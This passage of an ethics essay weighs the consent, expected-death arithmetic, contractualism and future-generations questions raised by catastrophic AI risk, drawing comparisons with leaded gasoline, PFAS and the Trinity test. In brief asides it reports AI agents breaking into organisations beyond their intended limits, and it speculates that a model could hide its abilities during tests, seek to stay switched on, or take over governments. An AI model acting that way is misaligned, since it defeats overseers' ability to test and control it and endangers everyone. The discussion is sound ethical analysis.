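### From these incidents to a catastrophe

If even a few of the lawsuits are well founded, AI already harms both users and third parties. The sexual images and the break-ins would be enough to show harm to third parties without any of the lawsuits. The number of cases is not a reliable measure of how much harm AI does, because many families never sue, and some of those who do will fail to prove that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot.

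Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from these cases is even harder. The deaths at the Bayway refinery could not settle whether leaded exhaust was dangerous, and a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager is likewise very little evidence of whether a far more capable system could kill people on a large scale.

The agents' break-ins are more relevant because the agents acted outside the limits their developers had intended, which is evidence that such limits can fail. But the developers could still stop the agents once they noticed, and the affected organisations survived. Nobody can work out from these cases how often a future system would get out of control, or whether anyone could stop it.

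The absence of an AI catastrophe so far isn't much reassurance either. Leaded gasoline was sold for two years without a recognised poisoning among motorists, and that proved little about its safety. ChatGPT had been on sale for less than four years when these cases reached the courts, and nobody has yet built the systems that worry people most.

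## Catastrophic AI risk: consent and benefit

An AI catastrophe would kill people whether or not they had ever used AI. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI companies are already risking such a catastrophe and have no right to do so without asking the people who might die.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, who was deciding whether to release GPT-5 and released it that month. Nobody knew the probability of disaster in Altman's case. The benefits might be far greater than saving five minutes, but more lives were also at stake. Unlike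 the taxi driver, Altman did not ask the people he was putting at risk.

The comparison works only if an AI system could kill everyone. Häggström argues that engineers can in principle build a machine far better than people at taking control of the world, and that they may do so soon. Unless they also give it goals that suit us, it may pursue other goals at our expense. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so it could become dangerous without anyone intending harm. He accepts that the timing is open to reasonable debate.

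Dario Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, has written that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often such "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong. In the 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replied that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes disaster unlikely, he should explain it. Amodei's doubt is a good reason to be unsure about the risk, but not to conclude that it is small.

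### How large a risk is too large

No one can reduce the risk of disaster to zero. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off events that end in a world war. So there must be a risk low enough to accept from a new AI model. Suppose the chance that it kills everyone is one in a million:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths

Häggström calls the 8,000 deaths "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he doesn't think the calculation settles the matter. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justified a life of faith. People who multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses can similarly end up basing every decision on the least likely disasters. Häggström would give the deaths very serious weight without treating them as an automatic prohibition.

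Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) gives another reason for caution about such calculations of expected deaths. Its example is a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are not. With so many accidents, chance mostly evens out, and the law really will save about 100 people a year. But a catastrophic AI release would kill eight billion people and a safe one would kill nobody, so no release would kill the expected 8,000, and after a catastrophe there would be no further releases to even things out.

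The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name the highest risk of extinction they would accept to continue AI development. He called this number the "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2%, because other dangers threaten humanity and AI might save us from some of them. Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but he judges the current risk to be well into double digits.

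He also warns against applying a number like Aaronson's to one release at a time. If a company accepts a 2% risk for each new model, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe after n releases is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The total risk comes to 18% after 10 releases and passes 50% at the 35th. With several companies each releasing several models a year, 35 releases would not take long. To keep the total at Aaronson's 2% over 35 releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

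The risks are probably not independent, though. If all the models share one harmless design, later releases add little danger, and the total might stay close to 2%. If each model is more capable than the last, the risk per release could rise. Our having survived GPT-5 is weak evidence for choosing between these cases, since we would survive a 2% risk 98 times out of 100.

A company might reply that it adds less risk than these calculations imply, because a rival would build the same system anyway. Häggström lists this among the likely reasons for the race, along with each company's belief that it would be the safest winner. He answers that these reasons explain the companies' behavior but don't excuse it. If every company reasons this way, they all go ahead and none takes responsibility for the total risk.

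He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and he doubts that their safety tests can show this. Testers can try only a fraction of what users will try. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe. This last objection looks stronger now than it did in 2025, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test.

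Hansson gives a good example of why ordinary confidence isn't enough when the stakes are this high. A man checks a revolver and says he knows it's empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no.

### Why a company can't ask everyone

A surgeon needs consent from one patient at a time, but an AI company would need it from about eight billion people. Hansson saw a dilemma in any attempt to extend informed consent that far. If everyone has a veto, a single refusal stops the project, but without a veto, the people who refuse still face the risk. Häggström quotes Hansson's objection that anything less than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so it isn't informed consent.

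The same dilemma applies to much smaller risks. A pedestrian could veto every car in town, and a driver could veto the pedestrian's coal fire. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Häggström agrees that a universal veto would have halted the technological progress that made people rich, and he doesn't advocate one.

Medical consent also comes late in the process, when a patient accepts or refuses an operation that someone else has planned. People who face a new technology may want a say earlier, in what the options are.

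Hansson's own solution starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, and judges whole systems of risk to decide when that right may be overridden. A woman who lives beside a factory may never buy what it makes, but she may buy things from a factory beside someone else's home, and both neighbours may be better off overall. Hansson doesn't simply compare total benefits with total risks, because that would let a company endanger one person to enrich another. He also doesn't require every risk to benefit the person who bears it, because that would forbid a stranger's car journey, which does nothing for the pedestrian he might hit.

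A system like that could still leave all the dangerous work to one class of people while benefiting them only slightly. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement, that each person's exposure must be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". This rule doesn't require anyone's permission, so it could allow AI companies to put a farmer in Malawi at some risk even if she has never heard of them, provided she gets a fair share of the benefits.

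### Approval by a majority

Häggström thinks companies still need some kind of permission, and proposes democratic approval instead of individual consent. In 2025 he asked for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In 2026 he suggested that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work.

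The companies have nothing like this. Rogelberg reports that Amodei has admitted that no one elected him or Altman, and that he favours regulation partly because he is uncomfortable with a few people making such decisions. A law passed by Congress would give the companies some democratic authority, but Congress represents only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. A treaty could represent more people. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, which is probably the closest any decision about a technology has come to worldwide approval, although many of those governments were not elected.

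Even a worldwide majority could not consent on behalf of the people it outvoted. In democracies, majorities routinely outvote minorities on matters such as taxes and roads, and most of the losers accept the result, partly because they can try to reverse it at the next election, but nobody could reverse an extinction. This is a reason to require much more than 51% support, although it does not establish a particular percentage.

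A public statement in October 2025 set a similar condition, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Unlike Häggström's elections, the ban would keep superintelligence from being built if the public were indifferent, whereas at present that indifference lets the companies carry on.

Häggström believes a "silent majority" in the West already wants to slow down, and cites reports on American opinion from 2023 and British opinion from 2025. Those two countries have about 5% of the world's people. Poll answers also depend heavily on the question. Someone who tells a pollster she doesn't want AI to become smarter than humans may not have considered that it might cure her mother's dementia, and people who say yes to the cure may not have accepted a 2% chance of extinction to get it. Polls would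 be much better evidence of consent if respondents were asked about the possible cure and the possible extinction in the same question, and had time to think.

### What people alive today could gain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, argues that superintelligence could give people alive today centuries more life, whereas Häggström's taxi passengers would gain only five minutes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might find cures for disease and ageing.

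A one-in-a-million risk that AI kills everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. If AI really could prevent all deaths worldwide, delaying it by just over an hour would allow as many. A 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths, as many as a delay of about two and a half years would allow.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

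(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 0.97

So a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would still raise the average person's life expectancy. Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit of 20 extra years, which lowers the cut-off to 33%. The same formula gives different results for people of different ages:

| Years a person has left without superintelligence | Cut-off if success gives 1,400 years | Cut-off if success adds 20 years |
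|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 70 | 95% | 22% |

The startling figures in the middle column come almost entirely from assuming a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If medicine advances more modestly, a child and her grandfather have good reason to disagree about whether to launch the AI.

Waiting might also make superintelligence safer, so Bostrom works out how long to wait. In the basic version, the best delay in years is:

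t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). Suppose the risk is 50% today and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, so that r is about 0.105. The best delay is then a little over nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year of research would reduce it by about two more percentage points, but deaths from other causes during that year would cancel out the gain. If the risk started at 20%, the best delay would be only eight months.

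In his later models, Bostrom assumes that people are more cautious about risking the years they already have, which lengthens the delays somewhat. He also assumes that safety researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before using it widely. He thinks a badly run pause could do more harm than good, because development might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, or a government might build a dangerous amount of power to enforce the pause.

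Bostrom says that none of this is a policy recommendation. In a note above the online forum version, he adds that other important factors would affect the best timeline. For example, the models count only people alive now. Häggström finds these disclaimers too convenient, because Bostrom can cite them whenever someone calls the conclusions reckless.

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission more obvious, because heart patients choose whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on a patient against his will could not defend herself by showing that she had raised his life expectancy. Häggström also doubts that many people would take the gamble if asked. Bostrom himself notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Launching anyway because the calculation is favourable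 would be an unusually dangerous form of paternalism.

### Whether better prospects justify the risk

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on consent if improving each person's prospects is enough to justify a risk. One version of contractualism comes close to this view. Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably object to a rule. They compare objections one person at a time, so small benefits to many people can't be added together to outweigh one person's ruin.

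The "ex ante" and "ex post" views differ on when to assess people's objections to a risk. Suppose a disease kills one child in 1,000, and a vaccine prevents it but itself kills one child in 100,000. The ex ante view assesses objections before anyone is vaccinated, when the vaccine improves every child's prospects, so no child has a good objection. On the ex post view, which considers how things turn out, the objection of a child who dies from the vaccine still counts in full.

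If Bostrom's assumptions are right, the ex ante view seems to favour launching superintelligence over never building it, since nearly everyone's life expectancy would rise. But *On Ex Ante Contractualism* explains that the view favours whoever has the strongest individual claim, which has an odd implication for when to launch. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% now and would fall to 7% after ten years of research. Waiting would give a healthy young person about 180 extra years of life expectancy (13% of 1,400). For a patient who will die this year, launching now offers an 80% chance of 1,400 years, or 1,120 years. The patient's claim is stronger, and because contractualists don't add claims together, it would prevail even against the claims of billions of young people. Hardly anyone would accept that one dying patient could justify raising the risk of extinction by 13 percentage points.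 *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging outcomes instead.

In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen finds problems with both views and proposes counting the harm people actually suffer as well as the risks they live under. On his proposal, people could object to living for years under a threat of extinction even if the catastrophe never came.

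*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation for victims as part of what justifies a useful but risky activity. Nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction, so people exposed to that risk would have to receive anything they are owed beforehand.

A further difficulty is that philosophers can use "a 2% risk" to mean either an objective chance of harm or our uncertainty about whether harm will happen. Suppose one of 50 sealed bottles of medicine contains poison. A doctor who picks one at random and gives it to a patient might say that the risk is 2%, but that bottle is either deadly or safe. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that an objection should become weaker only when harm is objectively unlikely, not merely because we don't know whether it will happen. A finished AI system may be like the bottle. If it already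 has goals that would lead it to kill people, the low probability that its developers assign to this reflects their ignorance and does little to weaken anyone's objection.

### General benefit in 1925 and now

Frank Howard of Ethyl also promised a general benefit when he called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God". The history of leaded gasoline suggests three things to check before believing a similar promise about AI.

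One question is whether the evidence comes from someone independent. Ethyl obtained a veto over what the Bureau of Mines published about leaded gasoline. Much of the enthusiasm about AI's future benefits comes from the companies that sell it. Bostrom openly assumes a lifespan of 1,400 years, based on the death rates of healthy young adults, but no medicine has yet given anyone such a lifespan. Outside scientists would have to test the promised treatments, outside evaluators would have to estimate the danger, and both would need to be free to publish what they found.

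There should also be no safer way to get the same benefit. Thomas Midgley denied that tetraethyl lead had any alternatives, although he knew of some. For AI, the alternatives include slower development and narrower systems for medical research. Bostrom accepts that these could change his conclusions. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without it.

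The people exposed to the risk must also get a share of the benefit. Bostrom's simple model assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. Someone with 40 years left who is certain not to receive the treatment can expect:

(1 − x) × 40 years

This is less than 40 for any risk above zero, so the launch can only harm her. With a 10% chance of getting the treatment, she could expect 176 years if the launch succeeded, and would benefit on average at any risk below 77%. Whether the launch benefits poor people in poor countries therefore depends mostly on whether they would have a real chance of treatment.

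Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have the most to gain and the least to lose. This holds only if they share in the benefits. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but his paper does not examine this. A commitment to share AI's benefits, comparable to the Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries, would give them more reason to expect a share, especially if governments made the commitment binding before the launch.

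### Where lead and PFAS fail as comparisons

Lead did its damage over decades and left nearly all its victims alive. Researchers could measure both lead and PFOA in people's blood, and regulators tightened the limits as the evidence grew. These corrections came far too late for many people, but they were still possible. After an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

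The danger is also much harder to estimate in advance, since nobody can calculate it as Yandell Henderson calculated the dose of lead in street air. Amodei's 2023 estimate of 10–25% and Häggström's double-digit estimate are both judgments, though both men can give reasons for them. Even a rule that everyone accepts is therefore difficult to apply. Two people who both set their limit at 2% could still disagree about whether AI development exceeds it.

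Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) compares careless harm from AI, such as a hiring system that discriminates against women, to leaded gasoline. It compares an AI that kills all humans to mustard gas. Two chemists studied a new variant of the gas in 1913, armies used it in 1917, and governments outlawed chemical weapons in 1925. The comparison captures how serious the danger might be, but mustard gas was useful only for hurting people, so banning it took nothing from ordinary people. A ban on superintelligence might deprive them of the cures that Bostrom hopes for.

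Altman and Amodei have also been more open about the danger than DuPont, which found PFOA in its neighbours' tap water and told nobody outside the company. Altman has said publicly that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us", and in May 2023 both men signed an open letter on the risk of extinction. People can therefore argue about the danger before the harm occurs, which DuPont's neighbours could not do. But warning people is not the same as getting their permission. DuPont's neighbours could have bought bottled water if the company had sent them an honest letter in 1984, while people who read Altman's warning have no equivalent precaution.

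### Whether the warnings are a strategy

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies' interests. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to keep asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to persuade politicians that only the companies can control what they have built. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them paused.

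Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings help companies avoid regulation, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using them to bring it about. He said the company was scaring people so that legislators would regulate open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, "out of existence". Both could be right about different companies or laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a political group that supports AI regulation, which we would expect if LeCun is right and which is hard to reconcile with Kayser-Bril's theory.

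A warning about AI can be true even if it helps the companies that make it. Researchers were publishing arguments about dangerous AI in 2008, before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, shares the concern. Häggström wants the companies to stop, so he is unlikely to be speaking on their behalf. Kayser-Bril has no document comparable to the tobacco industry's internal memo about Hirayama to show that AI executives privately disbelieve their own warnings. He thinks they more likely noticed that the message was effective than planned it in secret.

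Amodei denies that Anthropic's safety work is "safety theater", though he admits that commercial pressure makes it hard to balance safety and profits. The critics are right that executives who warn of extinction and keep building AI owe the public a better explanation than what their competitors are doing. That criticism is about the executives' conduct, so it would be just as serious if they fully believed their warnings.

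### The Trinity test

Häggström knows of one striking precedent for risking everyone's life at once, the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity. Before the test, physicists were not certain whether the explosion might start a chain reaction that ignited the atmosphere and ended life on Earth. Most of those involved thought it probably wouldn't, and three of them studied the problem more closely. Their report found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The Manhattan Project tested the bomb in July 1945 anyway.

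Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The report concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. It added that fully understanding these risks would take further research, but OpenAI released the model.

The physicists' report is dated 1946, however, a year after the test. By then atomic bombs had exploded over New Mexico, Hiroshima and Nagasaki without igniting the atmosphere. The report's last sentence is therefore weak evidence of how sure the physicists were on the morning of the test, although they had taken the possibility seriously enough to study it.

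Trinity is still a closer match than leaded gasoline for a danger that threatens everyone at once. A few people decided to run the test, no one outside the project could refuse the risk, and almost no one knew about it. If the test had ignited the atmosphere, a farmer in Brazil would have died along with the physicists, and he could not have escaped by moving.

We now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. If only objective risk matters, nobody in 1945 had grounds to complain about that danger, because it didn't exist. This seems too forgiving of the people in charge, who went ahead before they could be certain there was no such danger.

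More research before the Trinity test could only have told the physicists whether it was safe, because they couldn't change how the atmosphere behaves. More research on AI could also make the systems safer, so a delay would do more good. The physicists also faced their question only once, whereas AI companies face theirs with each more capable model. And the Manhattan Project was a wartime secret, so its leaders could hardly have consulted the public. AI companies have already told the public about the danger, and nothing comparable prevents them from waiting for the public's answer.

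## Risks to people not yet born

An AI company can't ask people who will be born in 2200 what risk they would accept, though it could, with great effort, ask people alive today. Its choices could affect future people in very different ways. A pollutant may injure someone who would have been born anyway, while a large change in how people live may determine who is born. If AI killed everyone, no one else would be born.

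### Pollution that outlasts the polluter

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks and kills thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born either way, so the technician's laziness was plainly worse for them. He is to blame even though they weren't alive when he skipped the check, just as a man who leaves a trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later.

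Lead left in soil can do the same kind of harm. Suppose a city puts off replacing the soil in a playground beside a busy road, and a woman who lives nearby is already pregnant. Two years later her daughter swallows some of the lead. The girl would have existed either way, so the delay left her worse off. A child whose mother drank PFOA in her tap water during pregnancy could make the same complaint against DuPont.

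Parfit's assumption becomes less likely to hold as time passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that a split-second delay would probably have led to a different child being conceived. If the technician had checked the tank, he would have got home later that evening, and two centuries later the population might have consisted of entirely different people as a result.

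### Choices that change who is born

In Parfit's best-known example, a community must choose whether to deplete or conserve resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards, though still well worth living. Depletion seems wrong because of what it does to the people who come later. But a policy that large also changes whom people marry and when they have children, and so who is born. Parfit says that even the British miners' strike of 1974 affected the timing of thousands of conceptions, because television closed down an hour early. He also asks how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways.

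This leads to an awkward argument:

1. If the community had conserved its resources, the people who live after the decline would never have been born.
2. Their lives are worth living, so never being born would not have been better for them.
3. Depletion is therefore not worse for any of them.
4. A choice that is worse for nobody can't be wrong.

It follows that depletion isn't wrong, which very few people believe. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and many respond by rejecting the fourth step. But most courts have reasoned similarly when children with serious genetic disorders sued over medical negligence without which they would not have been born. The courts rejected the claims because they could not see how the negligence had made the children worse off.

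A woman born in 1970 who lost six IQ points to leaded gasoline may owe her existence to the decision to sell it in 1923, because the fuel affected where people drove, worked and met. She therefore can't say that this decision made her worse off. But refiners could have stopped adding lead in 1971, when she was a toddler, without affecting whether she was born. Likewise, in every year that DuPont kept quiet about PFAS, it exposed people who were already living near its plant. The non-identity problem therefore gives a polluter very little excuse while it can still stop polluting, filter the water or clean up the soil.

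A society permanently damaged by AI is a harder case. Suppose AI systems, or a few people who control them, take over every government in 2035 and nobody can ever remove them. People born in 2235 live fairly comfortably but have no say in how they are governed. Without the takeover, none of them would exist, and nobody could have put things right for them afterward. If they have a complaint, it can't be that they would otherwise have been better off.

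### Whether those people have been wronged

Parfit himself thought it makes no moral difference who the later people are. He imagined two medical programmes, with enough money for only one. Under pregnancy testing, doctors would find and treat a condition that would otherwise leave the unborn child disabled. Under pre-conception testing, they would find women with a different condition that causes the same disability but always clears up within two months, and advise them to wait before conceiving. Each programme would prevent 1,000 cases a year. If the government cancelled pregnancy testing, the disabled children could say that they would otherwise have been healthy, but if it cancelled pre-conception testing, they couldn't, because their parents would have waited and had different children. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile, and a health minister would probably not choose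 between them on this basis.

Parfit concluded that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This principle applies to people who grow up with lead in their soil, PFAS in their blood or an AI government they can't remove. Comparing outcomes is harder when the numbers differ. If we add up everyone's wellbeing, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can count as better than a smaller one that flourishes. A hundred billion people in dull captivity under an AI might then be judged better than ten billion free ones. Parfit called this kind of conclusion "repugnant". Averaging wellbeing avoids it, but implies that a couple shouldn't have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier.

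The day before he died, Parfit submitted *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), in which he proposed counting both how much an outcome benefits people in total and how much it benefits each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that theories of this sort don't yet explain how to balance such values when they conflict.

Other philosophers think an action can violate future people's rights without making them worse off. Suppose an airline clerk refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The clerk saved Smith's life but still violated his right to fair treatment. A person might likewise have a right not to have an industrial chemical put into her blood, even if she owes her existence to the industry that made it. This argument fits PFAS well because her complaint doesn't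 depend on her becoming ill. People ruled by an AI could also claim a right to govern themselves, even if they lived comfortably.

Parfit replied that someone who is glad to be alive may in effect waive such a right, much as we assume an unconscious patient would agree to an urgent operation. This reply is less convincing for people who grow up under an AI's control, because the AI may have shaped what they are glad about.

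Parfit's later argument is stronger. Any child Sarah has will die at forty of a disease. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think that Sarah may have a child and that Clare should wait. But if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so Parfit concluded that Clare's mistake must be passing up a better alternative, not violating her child's rights. A defender of rights could answer that both children had a claim to a full life, but only Sarah had a good enough reason to override it, because she couldn't have a child any other way. AI companies are more like Clare, since they could develop the technology more slowly.

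One can also argue that an act harms a person even if she would never have been born without it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that causing someone pain, disease, disability or death harms them even if they are no worse off overall. Seana Shiffrin gives the example of a gold bar that is dropped from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head, leaving you richer but still hurt. By this reasoning, PFOA harms a person if it gives her kidney cancer, even if she would never have been born had the company not released it.

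Small losses are harder to count as harms if harm means being in a bad state. Someone who scores 108 on an IQ test instead of 111 because of lead in the soil isn't in pain or disabled, and hardly anyone would call a score of 108 a bad state. We notice the loss only by comparing her with how she, or someone else in her place, might have been. The same is true of a comfortable but powerless life under an AI, so Parfit's comparison handles these cases better.

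The American philosopher David Boonin instead accepts the awkward conclusion. He considers a wealthy society that chooses a risky energy policy to raise its standard of living slightly. Five hundred years later, toxic waste leaks and kills tens of thousands of people who would never have existed under a safer policy. Boonin admits that it is hard to believe this choice isn't wrong, but he thinks every other solution is less plausible. According to Parfit, Boonin points out that most people don't think it wrong to keep a small sum of money that could have saved the life of a sick child far away. But the person who keeps the money didn't make the child ill, whereas the society buried the waste.

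Parfit wrote that if he had thought the identity of future people made a moral difference, he would have been tempted to suppress this argument, so that nobody would use it as a reason to care less about the distant future.

### If nobody is born

Parfit also imagined that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. The choice is worse for nobody, but Parfit still thought it would very probably be a terrible mistake, because of what later people could have achieved over the next million or billion years.

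Nick Bostrom put a number on what extinction would cost. On conservative assumptions, he estimated that 10¹⁶ people, or ten quadrillion, could still live on Earth. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, philosophers who think we should give the far future much more weight, use lower figures. Even these are enormous compared with the number of people alive now:

| Whose lives count | Number of people | Expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction |
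|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's very conservative estimate of future people | 100 trillion | 100 million |
| The estimate they find more reasonable | 1 quadrillion | 1 billion |
| Bostrom's estimate | 10 quadrillion | 10 billion |

If these future lives count in full, they outweigh nearly everything else. On Bostrom's figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 100 trillion lives. At today's death rate, about 6 billion people would die during a century's delay in building superintelligence. Even if superintelligence could have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would be an easy choice by this count if it made AI even slightly safer.

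One objection is that extinction would kill the present generation but deprive the ten quadrillion future people of nothing, because they would never have existed. Calling the ten billion in the table "deaths" is therefore misleading. *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) offers a theory on which we have a moral duty-like reason not to create lives insofar as they contain suffering, but no such reason to create happy ones. If that is right, the suffering in a society permanently damaged by AI would count heavily against the companies that caused the damage, while the loss of happy future lives would not.

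Like Parfit, many people find this hard to accept in the case of extinction. But counting possible future lives also has a serious problem, because there could be enough of them to outweigh every other concern. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million would be worth a billion lives, so in principle it could justify letting a billion living people die. An executive who claimed to act for ten quadrillion people could justify far more than Frank Howard did when he defended leaded gasoline.

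Bostrom also made larger estimates that allow for space colonies and for minds that run on computers. Häggström notes that some of these are so large that even a risk of one in 10³⁰ would mean trillions of expected lives lost. Anyone who took that literally would find even everyday actions too risky.

Häggström has some sympathy for counting future lives but has come to think it "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI. If a system might kill everyone we love by 2030, we already have reason enough to stop it. This argument is probably the best way to persuade a legislator, but it works less well against Bostrom's case for risking extinction to give people alive today much longer lives. If everyone alive agreed to that gamble, their own deaths would be a much weaker objection, and the main reason to refuse would be the people who might have lived later.

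### Complaints about small risks

Contractualists avoid the swamping problem because they compare objections one person at a time. The Oxford philosopher Emma Curran argues that this leaves people in the far future with very little claim on our help. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country:

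100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 expected lives

Helping the citizens would be expected to save fifty lives rather than ten, but each patient faces nearly certain death without treatment, while each citizen would gain only a five-in-ten-million better chance of survival. Curran compares the citizens to a man who sees a child choking across a road and ought to help her, despite a tiny risk that a car will hit him.

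An AI catastrophe would kill all of the citizens or none of them, whereas drivers run separate risks. If the citizens' risks were separate too, the research would save roughly 50 people, even if nobody could name them yet. As it is, the philanthropist can be almost certain that his donation will save no one, and he would have to explain that to the ten patients.

This reasoning seems to rule out some sensible precautions. In a companion paper, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of destroying a city of ten million people. Most of us think a government should protect the city, even if the same money could save one patient elsewhere. Curran replies that evacuation plans and stronger buildings work reliably in a disaster, so over a long enough period we can expect them to save somebody. But she argues that we have so little control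 over the far future that we can't expect efforts to steer it to work, even in the long run. She thinks contractualists should prefer something closer to a "sure thing", such as leaving money in trust. Removing lead from a playground would qualify, since it would almost certainly protect children there for decades.

Curran's argument is about whom to help, so it is a much weaker excuse for a company that creates the danger. The man at the roadside may have to accept a tiny risk to save a child, but that doesn't mean a driver may impose such a risk on him to get home sooner. The probabilities may also be much larger than in her example. If Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is close to right, a company that holds back could improve each person's chances by far more than five in ten million, unless a rival took its place.

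Curran also sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that the number of future people stays the same, which can't be true if humanity goes extinct. In that case, no later people would exist to object. If humanity survives, later people can say that an earlier generation gambled with their existence, but they lost nothing from the gamble.

Lead and PFAS left victims who could object, and whose teeth and blood provided evidence of the harm. The same kinds of evidence could help people living with lasting damage from AI, if they were still free to collect it. These histories are much less useful as a guide to extinction, because each response depended on living people who could be tested and could complain.

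### Who can speak for future people

Since future people can't object in advance, someone alive now has to do it for them. A lawyer for a child acts for a particular person, but a representative of the people of 2200 would have to speak for whoever turns out to live then, because the decisions she advises on would determine who those people are.

Wales has tried this on a small scale. A 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises Welsh public bodies, reviews how well they plan for the long term and makes recommendations. Those bodies must respond publicly to the recommendations, but they can reject them if they give reasons. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway near Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. The first minister cited the road's cost as well as the environmental damage, so it is unclear how much her opposition mattered.

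A commissioner like this would have little effect on an AI company in California, and advice that a government can decline is weak protection against extinction. Future people may not always need a representative, though. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol partly because it would also protect people already alive. With superintelligence, the interests of living and future people could diverge sharply. Unlike future people, a seventy-year-old can vote, and if she hopes for a cure for ageing, she has a strong reason to want superintelligence soon.

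## What the law offers people who never bought the product

Unlike people born in 2200, people alive today can go to court, even over a product that somebody else bought. A leading American case on this began in March 1962, when Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a new Rambler station wagon. Six weeks later, while she was driving it, sparks flew from underneath, and the car swerved across the road into Anna May Waters's vehicle. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose.

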